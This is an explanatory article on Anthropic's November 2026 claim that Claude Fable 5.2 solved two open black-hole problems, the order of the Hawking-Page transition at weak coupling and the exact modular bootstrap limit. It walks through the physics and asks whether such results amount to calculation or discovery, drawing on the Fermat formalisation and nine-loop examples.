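# Do Claude's November 2026 physics results herald a revolution in scientific discovery?

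## What Anthropic announced in November 2026

In November 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Both concern black holes and are part of the search for quantum gravity, the theory that would join Einstein's general relativity with quantum mechanics. One is a calculation that physicists set out in 2003 and never finished. The other concerns the exact limit of a method that physicists had used for more than fifteen years. Within a week a French news outlet asked whether such results herald a revolution in scientific discovery.

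Claude is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and work through mathematics. Anthropic offers several versions and credits the physics results to Claude Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November with Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's release announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone may use it, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

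A model of this kind can also work as an agent, working through a long task by itself, running code and using tools, and many agents can work side by side. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 for an operating system and that 1,000 agents completed one in about eight days. For the black-hole calculation of 2003, Reed (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two black-hole problems*, describes a small research group made up of copies of Claude. "Claude solved the problem" is therefore shorthand for several copies of one program working on it together.

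### Black holes and quantum gravity

Physicists divide roughly into experimenters, who build instruments and observe, and theorists, who work out what follows from a set of equations, often for situations that nobody can yet create in a laboratory. Claude's two results are theoretical. They involved no telescopes, and astronomers learn nothing from them about any particular black hole.

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. General relativity, which predicts black holes, treats gravity as the curving of space and time. The magazine Nautilus quotes the physicist John Wheeler's summary: "Spacetime tells matter how to move; matter tells spacetime how to curve." Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and particles, is quite different. *On Physics* (Giddings, 2026) explains it with a ball. An ordinary ball thrown towards one of two friends standing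 near each other takes one path or the other. In the analogous quantum experiment, a ball aimed between the two friends goes to both.

Each theory works very well in its own domain, but physicists do not know how to apply the quantum rules to space and time themselves. This gap matters at the centre of a black hole, where general relativity predicts a singularity. *Singularities in Space-Time Prove Hard to Kill* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) describes a singularity as a point where time seems to stop and prediction becomes impossible. Physicists hope to find a theory, called quantum gravity, that works where general relativity breaks down. Giddings expects it to change our picture of the world even more radically than the original quantum revolution did.

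Since experiments cannot reach the conditions where the two theories meet, theorists work with simplified universes. One of their best tools is holography, a correspondence between a theory with gravity and a theory without gravity in one dimension fewer. It is named after the hologram, a flat film that holds a three-dimensional picture. Both theories describe the same thing in very different ways, so a physicist who gets stuck on the one with gravity can calculate in the other. For example, when a simplified universe full of hot gas gets hot enough, a black hole suddenly replaces the gas. Physicists call this the Hawking-Page transition, after Stephen Hawking and Don Page, who described it in 1983. In the theory without gravity, it corresponds to "deconfinement", in which particles that normally stick together come loose, as *Thermal Giant Graviton Expansion* (2026), a technical paper on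 such theories, notes.

The 2003 problem was worth posing because physicists could cross over from the calculation with gravity to the quantum one. Reed explains that once the imagined universe shrinks towards the scale at which spacetime has no definite shape, the calculation with gravity becomes impossible, but physicists can still in principle do the quantum one. In practice, they had known for more than twenty years what they needed to compute, and nobody had finished the calculation.

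### From the preprint to the longer post

The earliest of the November documents, dated 7 November, is a preprint, a paper released before journal review. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026), it deals with the transition at weak coupling, where particles interact so weakly that physicists can calculate results term by term. The 2003 study had left two possibilities, one abrupt change or two gradual ones, and the preprint supplies a coefficient that bears on which is correct. It attributes the calculation to an internal Claude research model and gives no version number.

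Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 two days later. In the announcement, it said that during testing before release the new models had "solved two open problems in the physics of black holes". The claim appears in the middle of a long list, between three electronic devices that the models designed and some progress in robotics. 余 (2026), in *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, observed that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time and that the release strengthened its claim to lead the field. This financial interest is a reason to look closely at the physics, but it is not evidence that the physics is wrong, and other people can check a mathematical result.

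The launch also dates the second result. The 7 November preprint covers only the phase transition, but the 9 November announcement refers to two problems. Deutscher, reporting on the launch the same day, also mentioned two questions about black holes, and 余 described both on 10 November. According to 余, the 1983 work had shown that a black hole forms all at once as a universe heats up, the way water boils, but the method held only for universes large enough for relativity to apply. Fable 5.2 found that the change is just as sudden in very small universes, where only a quantum description works.

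The other result, according to 余, is the precise limit of the modular bootstrap, a method for ruling out candidate theories of quantum gravity in simplified universes. The method starts from a theory's partition function, a sum over all the energy levels the theory allows, and uses a symmetry of that sum to restrict what the levels can be. A proposed theory that violates the restrictions cannot exist. *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics*, a paper from October 2026, shows that physicists were arguing about what such limits mean for black holes only weeks before Anthropic's launch.

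Atlantico's *L'IA, moteur absolu de la découverte scientifique* ("AI, the absolute engine of scientific discovery", 2026) appeared on 15 November, six days after both results became public. In it, three specialists discussed what Claude's results amount to. They wrote two days before Anthropic published its longer explanation, so they were reacting to the launch and whatever else was public by then. Atlantico said both problems had been open for decades, which is fair for the 2003 calculation but generous for the modular bootstrap, if physicists have used that method for only a little more than fifteen years.

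The longer explanation, Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026), is dated 17 November. It begins, "Claude has solved two open problems in theoretical physics," and adds that both concern black holes and the search for a theory of quantum gravity. Separate parts of the post then cover Claude's methods, the Hawking-Page transition and the modular bootstrap. Anthropic again credits Fable 5.2 by name, although the preprint had named no version.

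Solving an open problem means finding an answer nobody had found before, whether or not that answer matters much. "The search for a theory of quantum gravity" is also a long way from a theory of quantum gravity. A reader who saw only the headlines could easily miss these distinctions. Reed, summarising the post on 19 November, judged the practical lesson narrower than the headlines, namely that one long-running question about black holes now has a completed calculation.

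### Fermat's Last Theorem

Atlantico also reported that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and counted this as a third achievement alongside the two in physics. The theorem, which Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book around 1637, states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles gave the first proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long and took mathematicians months to verify.

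Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. The Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed doing this for Wiles's proof about a decade after it appeared, and in 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community effort to do it in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's researcher Tianyi Peng set out to see whether Claude could make some progress on the task. Working largely autonomously for eleven days, Claude completed the first full computer-checked proof of the theorem, producing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

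This is impressive, but it differs in kind from solving an open problem. Before Claude began, mathematicians already had a proof that showed why the theorem was true. Formalising that proof made it checkable by machine, which removed the need to trust human readers. Nobody knows the answer to an open problem, and sometimes nobody knows how to find it either.

The eleven-day figure also comes from earlier work than Atlantico's presentation suggests. Anthropic published that work, done with an unreleased model, on 4 September. The November news, as Deutscher reported, was that Fable 5.2 had formalised the theorem in 30 hours, roughly a ninth of the time, with 1,000 agents working in parallel. According to 余, Claude Opus 5.5, a weaker Anthropic model, finished only 26 per cent of the job in 18 hours with the same number of agents, then all but stalled. This counts against the idea that the amount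 of computing alone explains Fable 5.2's speed.

### The question in Atlantico

Atlantico asked whether AI merely accelerates calculation or is a true engine of scientific discovery. Two months earlier, Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who now writes about science, had drawn a similar distinction when discussing a different piece of work. He had challenged AI companies to carry out an exceptionally long calculation in particle physics, and a month later Claude had done it. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains that he chose a calculation because its difficulty is easier to judge. New ideas are "mysterious things", and nobody knows how hard one is to find until it has been found. With a computation, researchers can know in principle how to do it even when it is out of reach.

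The 2003 problem looks like the same sort of case, since physicists had already set out the calculation. Whether that makes its solution less of a discovery depends on how one defines discovery, as does much of this debate. It also depends on what Claude did. If a physicist chose the problem, supplied the method and caught the errors, "engine" is too strong a word for Claude's part. Someone also has to confirm that the answers are right, which takes work when the calculation is too long for people to finish.

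A separate doubt is whether the two results, even if fully accepted, bring a theory of quantum gravity any closer. *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Farmer, 2026) answers with a flat no in its title, but it targets a recurring kind of headline about AI and physics in general, and its opening does not mention Claude's two results.

If a company's software does most of a calculation, it is unclear whose name belongs on the paper and who answers for a mistake in it. The journalist Dan Kagan-Kans raised the question of physicists' livelihoods in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026), published on the same day as Anthropic's longer post. Its subtitle is "AI can now do the calculations. What's left for theoretical physicists?" That article, too, is about AI in physics in general.

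Atlantico used the word "revolution" for what might be coming, but a revolution does not neatly match either the accelerator or the engine. A machine that only calculated, but did so quickly and cheaply enough, might change physics more than one that had an original idea every few years.

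## The two black-hole problems and Claude's answers

Both problems concern anti-de Sitter space, a kind of universe quite unlike ours. Its negative curvature makes it behave like a closed box. A stone thrown outwards always falls back, and light can travel to the edge and return in a finite time. Hot gas, which in our universe would eventually leak away into empty space, stays contained, so a theorist can ask what it settles into at a given temperature.

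### Gas or black hole

In 1983 Hawking and Page compared plain hot gas with a black hole surrounded by its own radiation. Whichever has the lower free energy prevails. Free energy is the energy minus the temperature times the entropy, and entropy is roughly a count of the microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. The gas prevails when the box is cold, because energy then dominates the comparison and the gas has less of it. A black hole has a lot of energy but an enormous entropy, so its free energy falls faster than the gas's as the temperature rises.

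Hawking and Page worked with three dimensions of space, but the version relevant to Claude's result has four. If the universe's radius of curvature is set to 1, then in the units theorists use, a black hole with horizon radius r has temperature (2r² + 1)/(2πr) and free energy proportional to r²(1 − r²). On the same scale, the free energy of the gas is practically zero.

That temperature is at least about 0.450 for every r, so in a colder universe no black hole can stay in balance with its surroundings. Between 0.450 and 0.477 a black hole could exist, but the gas still has less free energy. At r = 1, where the temperature is 3/(2π), or about 0.477, the black hole's free energy falls through zero, and at higher temperatures the black hole is the stable state. Its horizon is already as large as the universe's curvature radius at that transition, so no small black hole forms first and slowly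 grows.

Physicists call a jump like this, or like the boiling of water, a first-order transition. In a continuous transition, the change is gradual. Iron, for example, gradually loses its magnetism as it heats up, until none is left at a definite temperature. The 2003 problem was whether the transition is first-order or continuous when the universe is too small for the calculation above to make sense.

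### The same change without gravity

Holography offers a way around this problem by pairing this universe with 𝒩 = 4 super Yang-Mills theory, a theory of particles without gravity, in three dimensions of space. Here 𝒩 is the number of supersymmetries, which are symmetries between the theory's matter particles and its force carriers. The theory is related to the one that describes quarks and gluons inside an atomic nucleus. Quarks come in three "colours", which are a kind of charge. In 𝒩 = 4 super Yang-Mills, physicists can choose any number of colours, N, and holography works best when N is very large.

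Space in this theory is the three-dimensional analogue of a sphere's surface. Because this space is closed, field lines can end only on charges within it, so the total colour charge must be zero, just as the total electric charge would be. Even particles that barely interact can therefore appear only in colour-neutral combinations. When the space is cold, the number of these combinations does not depend much on N. When it is hot, there are so many particles that neutrality hardly restricts them, and each of the roughly N² kinds of particle contributes separately.

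*Delayed Deconfinement and the Hawking-Page Transition* (Tizzano, 2020) gives the usual criterion, which is that a theory is confined if its free energy is of order one and deconfined if it is of order N². Edward Witten identified this change with the Hawking-Page transition in 1998, and the sizes match, since the free energy of a large black hole is also proportional to N². The transition can be sharp only because N, the number of colours, is large. On a finite sphere, a theory with only a few colours would change smoothly.

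The other dial is the coupling λ, which sets how strongly the particles interact. In the theory with gravity, λ fixes how big the universe is compared with the strings that string theory takes as the basic constituents of matter. The radius of curvature, measured in string lengths, is λ to the power ¼. When λ is huge, the universe is large and smooth, and Hawking and Page's calculations apply. At λ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.56 of a string length. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two open problems* (2026), the longer post of 17 November, says that spacetime no longer has a definite shape in this regime.

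The particle theory, on the other hand, gets easier as λ shrinks. Sundborg (1999), in *The Hagedorn Transition, Deconfinement and N=4 SYM Theory*, chose 𝒩 = 4 super Yang-Mills because its expansion in powers of the coupling works at both very short and very long distances. In the theory of real quarks, the interaction becomes strong at long distances and the expansion breaks down. With the interactions switched off, the number of colour-neutral states grows exponentially with energy, like e^(E/T_H), where T_H is a constant called the Hagedorn temperature. At temperature T, each state of energy E has weight e^(−E/T). Above T_H, the number of states grows faster with energy than the weights shrink, so the weighted sum over states becomes infinite. For this theory on a sphere of radius 1, T_H is 1/ln(7 + 4√3), or about 0.380.

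A transition occurs at 0.477 when λ is enormous and at about 0.380 when λ is almost zero. Hawking and Page had shown that the first is abrupt. Sundborg's work did not settle whether the second is too, for a reason explained by the effective action below.

### What the 2003 paper left undecided

In *The Hagedorn/Deconfinement Phase Transition*, Aharony, Marsano and colleagues (2003) reduced the problem to the behaviour of a single number, u. Theorists can describe a hot system by treating time as a circle that gets shorter as the temperature rises. When a test particle is carried once around this circle, its colour changes, and N angles describe the change. If the angles are spread evenly over 360 degrees, their directions cancel out and the theory is confined. If they bunch together, it is deconfined. The number u measures this bunching. It is 0 for an even spread and would reach 1 if all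 the angles were equal.

For each u there is an effective action, which works like a cost, and the system settles at the u that costs least. Near the transition the action is

S = N² (m²|u|² + b|u|⁴).

Here m² is just the conventional name for the coefficient, and it can be negative. It is positive when the sphere is cold, zero at the Hagedorn temperature, and negative above it. The coefficient b comes from the interactions and is zero without them.

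When b = 0, both terms are zero at the Hagedorn temperature, so every value of u from 0 to ½ has the same free energy. Beyond ½, the free energy rises, because the simple pattern of bunching would require a negative number of angles in some directions, which is impossible. Interactions, however weak, make the free energies differ, and the sign of b determines which values of u are favored.

If b is positive, u grows smoothly from zero at the Hagedorn temperature as m² goes negative, following |u|² = −m²/(2b). When m² = −b/2, u reaches ½ and a gap opens in the distribution of angles, which is a second continuous transition. If b is negative, u jumps from zero to ½ while m² is still slightly positive, because ½ then has the lower free energy. Aharony and colleagues' abstract gives the same alternatives: a single first-order transition, generically below the Hagedorn temperature, or two continuous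 transitions, the first at the Hagedorn temperature.

Finding the sign of b is hard because b first appears at order λ², which means calculating every diagram with three loops. Each diagram represents one way particles can interact, and each further power of λ adds another loop. Physicists have standard tools for such diagrams on flat space, but on a sphere the integrals over momentum become sums over the sphere's vibrations, with complicated factors wherever several vibrations meet. Many of the individual sums are infinite, and the infinities have to cancel without spoiling the theory's symmetries. Supersymmetry, which simplifies much else in 𝒩 = 4 super Yang-Mills, is little help because temperature breaks it.

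In 2004 Marcus Spradlin and Anastasia Volovich worked out the first correction to the Hagedorn temperature, which raises it by a fraction λ/(8π²). This locates the change slightly more accurately but doesn't determine b. In 2005 Aharony and the same four co-authors did the three-loop calculation for a simpler theory that has only gluons, and found an abrupt transition. The calculation remained unfinished for the 𝒩 = 4 theory, which is the one directly linked to Hawking and Page's work. That theory also has six kinds of scalar particle and four kinds of fermion, and the calculation must include their interactions with the gluons and each other.

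### A negative coefficient

The preprint of 7 November gives the coefficient as b = −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ², according to EconoTimes. EconoTimes does not name the gauge theory, but the case left unfinished in 2003 and tied to the Hawking-Page transition is 𝒩 = 4 super Yang-Mills. Because b is negative, the transition is first-order.

An example shows how this works. Take λ = 0.1, so that b = −1.48 × 10⁻⁵, and leave out the overall N² for now. At u = 0 the action is zero at any temperature. At |u| = ½ it is m²/4 + b/16. The two are equal when m² = −b/4, which comes to 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. At that value of m² the action looks like this, in units of 10⁻⁷:

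| \|u\| | m²\|u\|² | b\|u\|⁴ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | −0.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.354 | 4.6 | −2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | −9.3 | 0 |

There are two low points with a hill between them. In a slightly colder universe m² is larger, and u = 0 is lower. In a slightly hotter one m² is smaller, and ½ is lower. The system never settles anywhere on the hill, which is why the change is a jump. (Strictly, the low point on the right lies very near ½ rather than exactly on it, which shifts the numbers slightly.)

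The factor N² multiplies both terms, so it drops out of the comparison. The size of the answer depends on conventions. The example takes u as an average, with a maximum of 1, and b as the whole coefficient of |u|⁴. If the preprint had placed a factor of 2 somewhere else, the figure of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ would change, but the sign of b and the conclusion would not.

Near the Hagedorn temperature, m² changes by about 0.04 for each 1 per cent change in temperature, so a value of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ puts the jump roughly one part in a million below the Hagedorn temperature. At the same λ, Spradlin and Volovich's correction moves the Hagedorn temperature itself by more than one part in a thousand. If b had been positive and of the same size, u would have climbed smoothly from 0 to ½ over a temperature range of about two parts in a million, which would also look like a jump on any imaginable thermometer.

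So the two possibilities from 2003 were always going to be nearly indistinguishable in practice at weak coupling, but the difference still matters in principle. A first-order transition has two competing states at the same temperature, so the universe could in theory be superheated, like water that stays liquid above its boiling point. This can't happen in a continuous transition. Although the margin is tiny, the energy jump is large, about 0.375 N² in this example, in units set by the sphere's radius. But the action at the top of the hill between the two states is only 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ N², so N has to run into the thousands before the hill keeps them properly apart.

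### Weak, strong and in between

Claude's coefficient determines the order of the transition when λ is small and N is very large. Together with the 1983 result, it means that the transition is abrupt at both ends of the range. Anthropic says the sudden transition "persists" where spacetime has lost its definite shape. That is right about the weak end, but "persists" could suggest that somebody has followed the transition from one end to the other, which the calculation does not do. An expansion in powers of λ is useful when λ is small and Einstein's equations are useful when it is very large, but neither gives a reliable answer at, say, λ = 5.

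The simplest guess is that the transition stays abrupt at every λ. To be continuous somewhere in the middle, it would have to change from abrupt to continuous at one value of λ and back at another. There is also a physical reason to expect the transition to become more abrupt as λ grows. At strong coupling the Hagedorn temperature rises without limit, as λ to the power ¼, while the Hawking-Page temperature stays at 0.477. The margin between them, which is one part in a million at λ = 0.1, becomes very large, and the black hole takes over at a temperature far below the limit for the gas of strings. But this argument applies only at large λ and doesn't prove that the transition is abrupt at intermediate values.

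One way to study intermediate values of λ is to count something that does not depend on λ. Copetti, Grassi and colleagues did this with the superconformal index of 𝒩 = 4 super Yang-Mills in *Delayed Deconfinement and the Hawking-Page Transition* (2020), the paper behind Tizzano's talk. The index adds up the theory's states but gives bosons and fermions opposite signs, so most states cancel in pairs and the total is the same at every coupling. They found a first-order transition in the index, at a point that agrees well with the prediction from gravity. This supports the guess only indirectly, because the states that survive the cancellation correspond to rotating, electrically charged black holes at zero temperature, while the Hawking-Page transition involves everything in the box.

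The interpretation also has a gap. Aharony and colleagues calculated with particles on a sphere, and they suggested that deconfinement transitions in general may correspond to black holes forming in a matching string theory. This is well supported at strong coupling. But a universe half a string length across has no smooth spacetime in which to define a horizon, so "a black hole forms" is a way of describing the hot phase of the particle theory. The description is reasonable because the entropy is of order N² on both sides. But a news report that Claude showed black holes forming suddenly in tiny universes depends on that suggestion as well as on the coefficient.

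### Why a partition function limits a theory

The modular bootstrap concerns a simpler universe, also anti-de Sitter but with only two dimensions of space. No gravitational waves can cross its interior, and two masses at rest do not attract each other. Physicists were therefore surprised in 1992, when Máximo Bañados, Claudio Teitelboim and Jorge Zanelli found that it can still have black holes. It is a popular place to practise because physicists can study black holes with little else to keep track of.

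The matching theory without gravity has one dimension of space, a circle. Its main parameter is the central charge, c, which measures how many things in the theory can vary independently. A large c corresponds to a universe that is large compared with the scale at which quantum effects on gravity become strong. Each state has a number Δ, which is zero for empty space. The state's energy is E = Δ − c/12, so empty space has energy −c/12. Black holes start at E = 0, where Δ = c/12.

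The partition function is the sum of e^(−βE) over all the states, where β is 1 divided by the temperature. Theorists treat time in a hot system as a circle, here of length β. Space is also a circle, of length 2π. Together they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and either circle can count as space and the other as time. Swapping them gives the same torus at a different size, and overall size does not matter in these theories. So the partition function at β must equal the partition function at 4π²/β. Physicists replace β with the imaginary number τ = iβ/(2π), which turns the swap into τ → −1/τ.

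This is a severe restriction, because it links the hot theory to the cold one. Empty space dominates the sum at low temperature, while huge numbers of energetic states contribute at high temperature. The two results have to match exactly, so the lowest of those energetic states can't have too high an energy.

The swap changes nothing at β = 2π, and the partition function, plotted against the logarithm of β, is symmetric about that point. The curve is therefore flat there, and its third derivative is also zero. If we write y for 2πE, these two conditions mean that y·e^(−y) and (y³ − 3y² + y)·e^(−y) each sum to zero over all states. Empty space has y = −a, where a = πc/6.

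Next, subtract a multiple of the first condition from the second, choosing the multiple so that empty space drops out. What remains is that the sum of

y (y + a) (y − a − 3) e^(−y)

over all the other states has to be zero. If every one of those states had y greater than a + 3, each term would be positive, and positive numbers can't add up to zero. So at least one state must have y no greater than a + 3. Translated back, its Δ is at most c/6 + 3/(2π), or c/6 + 0.477.

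This version is a bit too simple to be useful, because every such theory contains copies of empty space with ripples at its edge. These begin at Δ = 2 and satisfy the bound without revealing anything new. In 2009 the physicist Simeon Hellerman removed the ripples and applied the same reasoning to the remaining states, which represent new objects. He found that the lowest of these has a Δ of at most about c/6 + 0.474, almost the same formula. For a universe with c = 1,200, where black holes start at Δ = 100, something other than rippling empty space must therefore appear by about Δ = 200.

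Hellerman's bound rules out any universe of this kind that contains nothing below Δ = 250, regardless of how the theory works inside. A universe whose first new objects are the lightest black holes, at Δ = 100, passes this test, but that does not show that such a theory exists. Physicists would most like to know about this case because it would be gravity without matter.

### From c/6 towards c/12

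Hellerman used the first and third derivatives. Each of the infinitely many others gives another condition. In 2013 Daniel Friedan and Christoph Keller used more of them and improved the bound for particular values of c. But for any fixed number of derivatives, the bound still approached c/6 as c grew, and the comparison with gravity matters at large c. Improving the bound there requires using more derivatives as c increases, and the calculations quickly become laborious.

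Scott Collier, Ying-Hsuan Lin and Xi Yin extrapolated such calculations in 2016 and estimated that the best possible bound would grow more slowly than c/9. In 2019 Nima Afkhami-Jeddi, Thomas Hartman and Amirhossein Tajdini found a much faster algorithm, used it to reach far larger c, and estimated a bound of about c/9.1. Later that year Hartman, Dalimil Mazáč and Leonardo Rastelli proved a somewhat weaker bound, c/8.503, by hand. In the universe with c = 1,200, the proof guaranteed a new object by Δ = 141, and the numerical work suggested the best possible guarantee was about 132.

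This left physicists with a rigorous bound that they knew was not the best possible. They also had a numerical estimate of the best bound, 9.1, but nobody could derive it or give a formula for it.

Anthropic describes Claude's second result, which has its own preprint, as the exact limit of the simplest version of the technique. In this field, the simplest version is the one set out above, which uses the swap τ → −1/τ and the energies but ignores how fast each state spins. The description fits the missing constant very well, although the post's summary gives no formula. If Claude found that constant, its value should be close to c/9.1, unless the earlier numerical work was badly off.

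Proving an exact limit takes much more than improving a bound. Any suitable combination of the conditions, such as the product of three factors above, proves some bound. Proving that a bound is the best possible also requires showing that no other combination can beat it. The usual way is to produce a list of energy levels that satisfies the swap condition and whose lowest new state sits exactly at the bound. No argument from the swap condition alone can rule out such a list, so the method can't improve the bound any further.

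Exact answers like this are rare. Hartman, Mazáč and Rastelli showed that a close relative of the problem has the same equations as a method for setting an upper limit on how densely spheres can pack. Mathematicians struggled for years to find the perfect function for that method in eight dimensions. Maryna Viazovska found it in 2016, and the work won her a Fields Medal. For most dimensions, nobody has found one. This shows why a very accurate numerical estimate could be in the literature for years without anybody finding the exact value, though it doesn't show that Claude's problem was equally hard.

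### Where the exact limit leaves the method

An exact limit near c/9.1 would end the search for cleverer combinations of the same conditions, because none could improve on it. It would also confirm, as the numerical results had suggested, that the simplest version can't reach c/12. That version can't rule out theories whose first new object lies between c/12 and the limit, whether or not such theories exist.

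The limit applies only to that version of the method. The article in Huxiu called it the precise limit of the modular bootstrap in general, which is too broad. Besides the swap, a real theory must have whole-number spins, which gives another symmetry, τ → τ + 1, that physicists can use together with the first. The number of states at each energy level must also be a whole number, whereas the simple method would accept 3.7 states. The list of energy levels that shows the simple method can't give a better bound may well break one of these rules, in which case no actual theory corresponds to it. It is not yet known how far versions that use these extra rules can lower the bound, or whether they can reach c/12.

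Neither result required anyone to decide what quantum gravity is. The negative b answers a yes-or-no question about one theory, while the exact limit is about a method, and its immediate use is to show physicists what they can't expect from that method.

### Open for how long?

Atlantico's phrase "open for decades" fits the phase transition, a question with roots in Sundborg's 1999 paper, but is hard to defend for the modular bootstrap. Hellerman's bound dates only from 2009, and the question of the best possible constant became definite later, as numerical estimates improved in 2016 and 2019. Counted from then, it had been open for seven to ten years. The problem could be dated to 1986, when John Cardy used the same symmetry, but he was estimating the number of states at very high energies, and a limit on the lowest energetic state came only with Hellerman.

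## Faster calculation or scientific discovery

Three specialists, Thomas Ambot, Jérôme Clech and Thomas Widemann, took up Atlantico's question of whether Claude is an accelerator of calculation or an engine of discovery. Ambot is an engineer and AI specialist. Clech has a doctorate from the École polytechnique and is an associate researcher at Sciences Po's Technology and Global Affairs Innovation Hub in Paris. Atlantico used the grander description in its headline but was more careful in its introduction. There it wrote that Claude's agents illustrate what AI can now do in research, and left open whether a revolution follows.

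Less than four months earlier, the same outlet, Atlantico, had published an article with nearly the opposite slant. *DeepMind et l'abduction manquante* (2026) reported Google DeepMind's view that AI can analyse but cannot yet "leap" to an entirely new framework, because it lacks abduction, the step from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. The article appeared in July, before the black-hole results, so it concerns AI in science generally.

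### What would count as each

Two problems that the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked on show the difference between calculating with a known theory and finding a new one. Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and in 1846 Le Verrier used Newton's laws to work out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. Astronomers in Berlin looked there and found Neptune within a degree of the spot. In 1859 he reported that Mercury's orbit was slightly off and again blamed an unseen planet. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree, and in 1915 Einstein showed that this follows from general relativity. More work with Newton's laws could only have measured the discrepancy more accurately, because explaining it took a new idea of what gravity is.

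Calculation here means carrying out a known procedure further than people could before. Somebody could write down the instructions in advance, and a specialist would understand each step. People lack only the time, patience or computing power to do it. Discovery, in the strict sense, means finding a new question, concept or method that other people can then use on other problems.

In everyday usage, "discovery" has a looser meaning. People say Le Verrier discovered Neptune, even though he relied on laws more than 150 years old. If finding out anything unknown is a discovery, then both of Claude's November results are discoveries, and so is calculating the next digit of π. Atlantico's question is interesting only if "discovery" is meant in the strict sense.

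Calculation is easily confused with solving well-defined problems, which have a fixed question and an answer that people can recognise as right or wrong. In *Vibe physics*, his March 2026 account of supervising Claude, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz comes close to equating the two when he describes how he assigns work to graduate students. Second-year students get well-defined projects with established methods and clear endpoints. More advanced students have to choose their own direction, decide which approximations matter, and sometimes realise that the original question was wrong.

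But a clear endpoint doesn't always come with an established method. Fermat's Last Theorem had a clear endpoint for more than 350 years before Wiles found a method to prove it. Sometimes a powerful method exists in one field, but nobody in another field has thought to ask the question it would answer. Much of Claude's work in physics has involved problems with one of the two but not the other.

In Schwartz's own project, for example, he gave Claude a second-year problem about the debris from colliding electrons and positrons, where the standard approximations break down at one particular point. The project took two weeks instead of the usual year. The finished paper contains a new factorisation theorem, a formula that splits a complicated process into simpler parts that physicists can calculate separately. Schwartz says there are few such theorems. So a project chosen for being routine produced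 a tool that others can use. But Claude's first version of the formula was wrong because Claude had carried it over from a different physical system, and Schwartz had to tell it which part to derive again.

### Nine loops

The nine-loop challenge is about as close to pure calculation as theoretical physics research gets. On 7 August 2026 Matt von Hippel, the former physicist who set it, wrote on his blog that he would take notice if AI solved some longstanding problems in his old field. One of them was to calculate the six-particle amplitude at nine loops in 𝒩 = 4 super Yang-Mills theory, which also appears in the Hawking-Page problem. An amplitude is a formula physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to scatter in a given way. Each loop adds a finer correction and makes the calculation far longer.

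Most such calculations stop at two or three loops, according to 张 (2026) in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, a report for China's Science and Technology Daily. A team led by Lance Dixon of Stanford University and the SLAC laboratory reached three loops for this amplitude in 2011 and eight in 2023.

Von Hippel chose a computation because he could judge its difficulty in advance. He had done this kind of work himself, having co-written *Six-Gluon Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory at Six and Seven Loops* (2019), one of the steps toward the eight-loop result.

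Physicists get results at this level with a method called the bootstrap, not by adding up diagrams. It shares a name and a general approach with the modular bootstrap but deals with scattering. Physicists write down the most general answer that the theory's principles allow, with unknown coefficients, and then impose conditions until only one answer is left.

As a toy example, suppose the answer must have the form ax² + bx + c. If it must stay the same when x becomes −x, then b is zero. If it must vanish at x = 1, then a = −c. If a separate argument shows that it equals 3 at x = 0, the answer is 3 − 3x², with no need to derive it directly. In the 2019 paper, von Hippel and his colleagues applied this method to a much larger space of functions, using the amplitude's symmetries and its predicted behaviour in various limits as the conditions. At nine loops the functions involve eighteen nested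 integrals, and the answer has more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients.

Two physicists at Anthropic gave the problem to Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier, publicly available model, through Claude Science, the company's system for researchers. According to 张, they started it with a one-sentence prompt, then asked only for progress reports every few hours. Over several days, Claude did the calculation by two independent routes, and all the coefficients agreed. Each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000. By the end of August the physicists had told von Hippel that his challenge was over, and Dixon later confirmed the result independently.

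In *It Got to My Field* (2026), a September post on his blog, 4gravitons, von Hippel wrote that the problem had "a clear recipe, honed and explained over multiple papers", though not an easy one. He had expected the recipe to need more computing power than most academics can afford, so that getting the answer cheaply would require a new technique, but the old recipe was enough. Another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. Von Hippel concluded that the result shows little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs, but a lot about what a theoretical physicist with $1,000 to spare can now do.

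Anthropic paid him about what he would have earned from journalism for the guest post in which he first described the result, and he had not looked through Claude's logs. He disclosed both facts. The payment does not appear to have influenced his verdict, which is less flattering than Anthropic might have hoped.

He also says that at least 90 per cent of the computing cost went on running Claude, and the rest on the calculation itself. If a person had written the code, the job would have needed about a tenth of the computing power. The phrase "accelerator of calculation" is therefore slightly misleading, because the ordinary programs physicists use still did the calculating. Claude replaced the skilled person who writes those programs, notices when they fail and keeps going for days.

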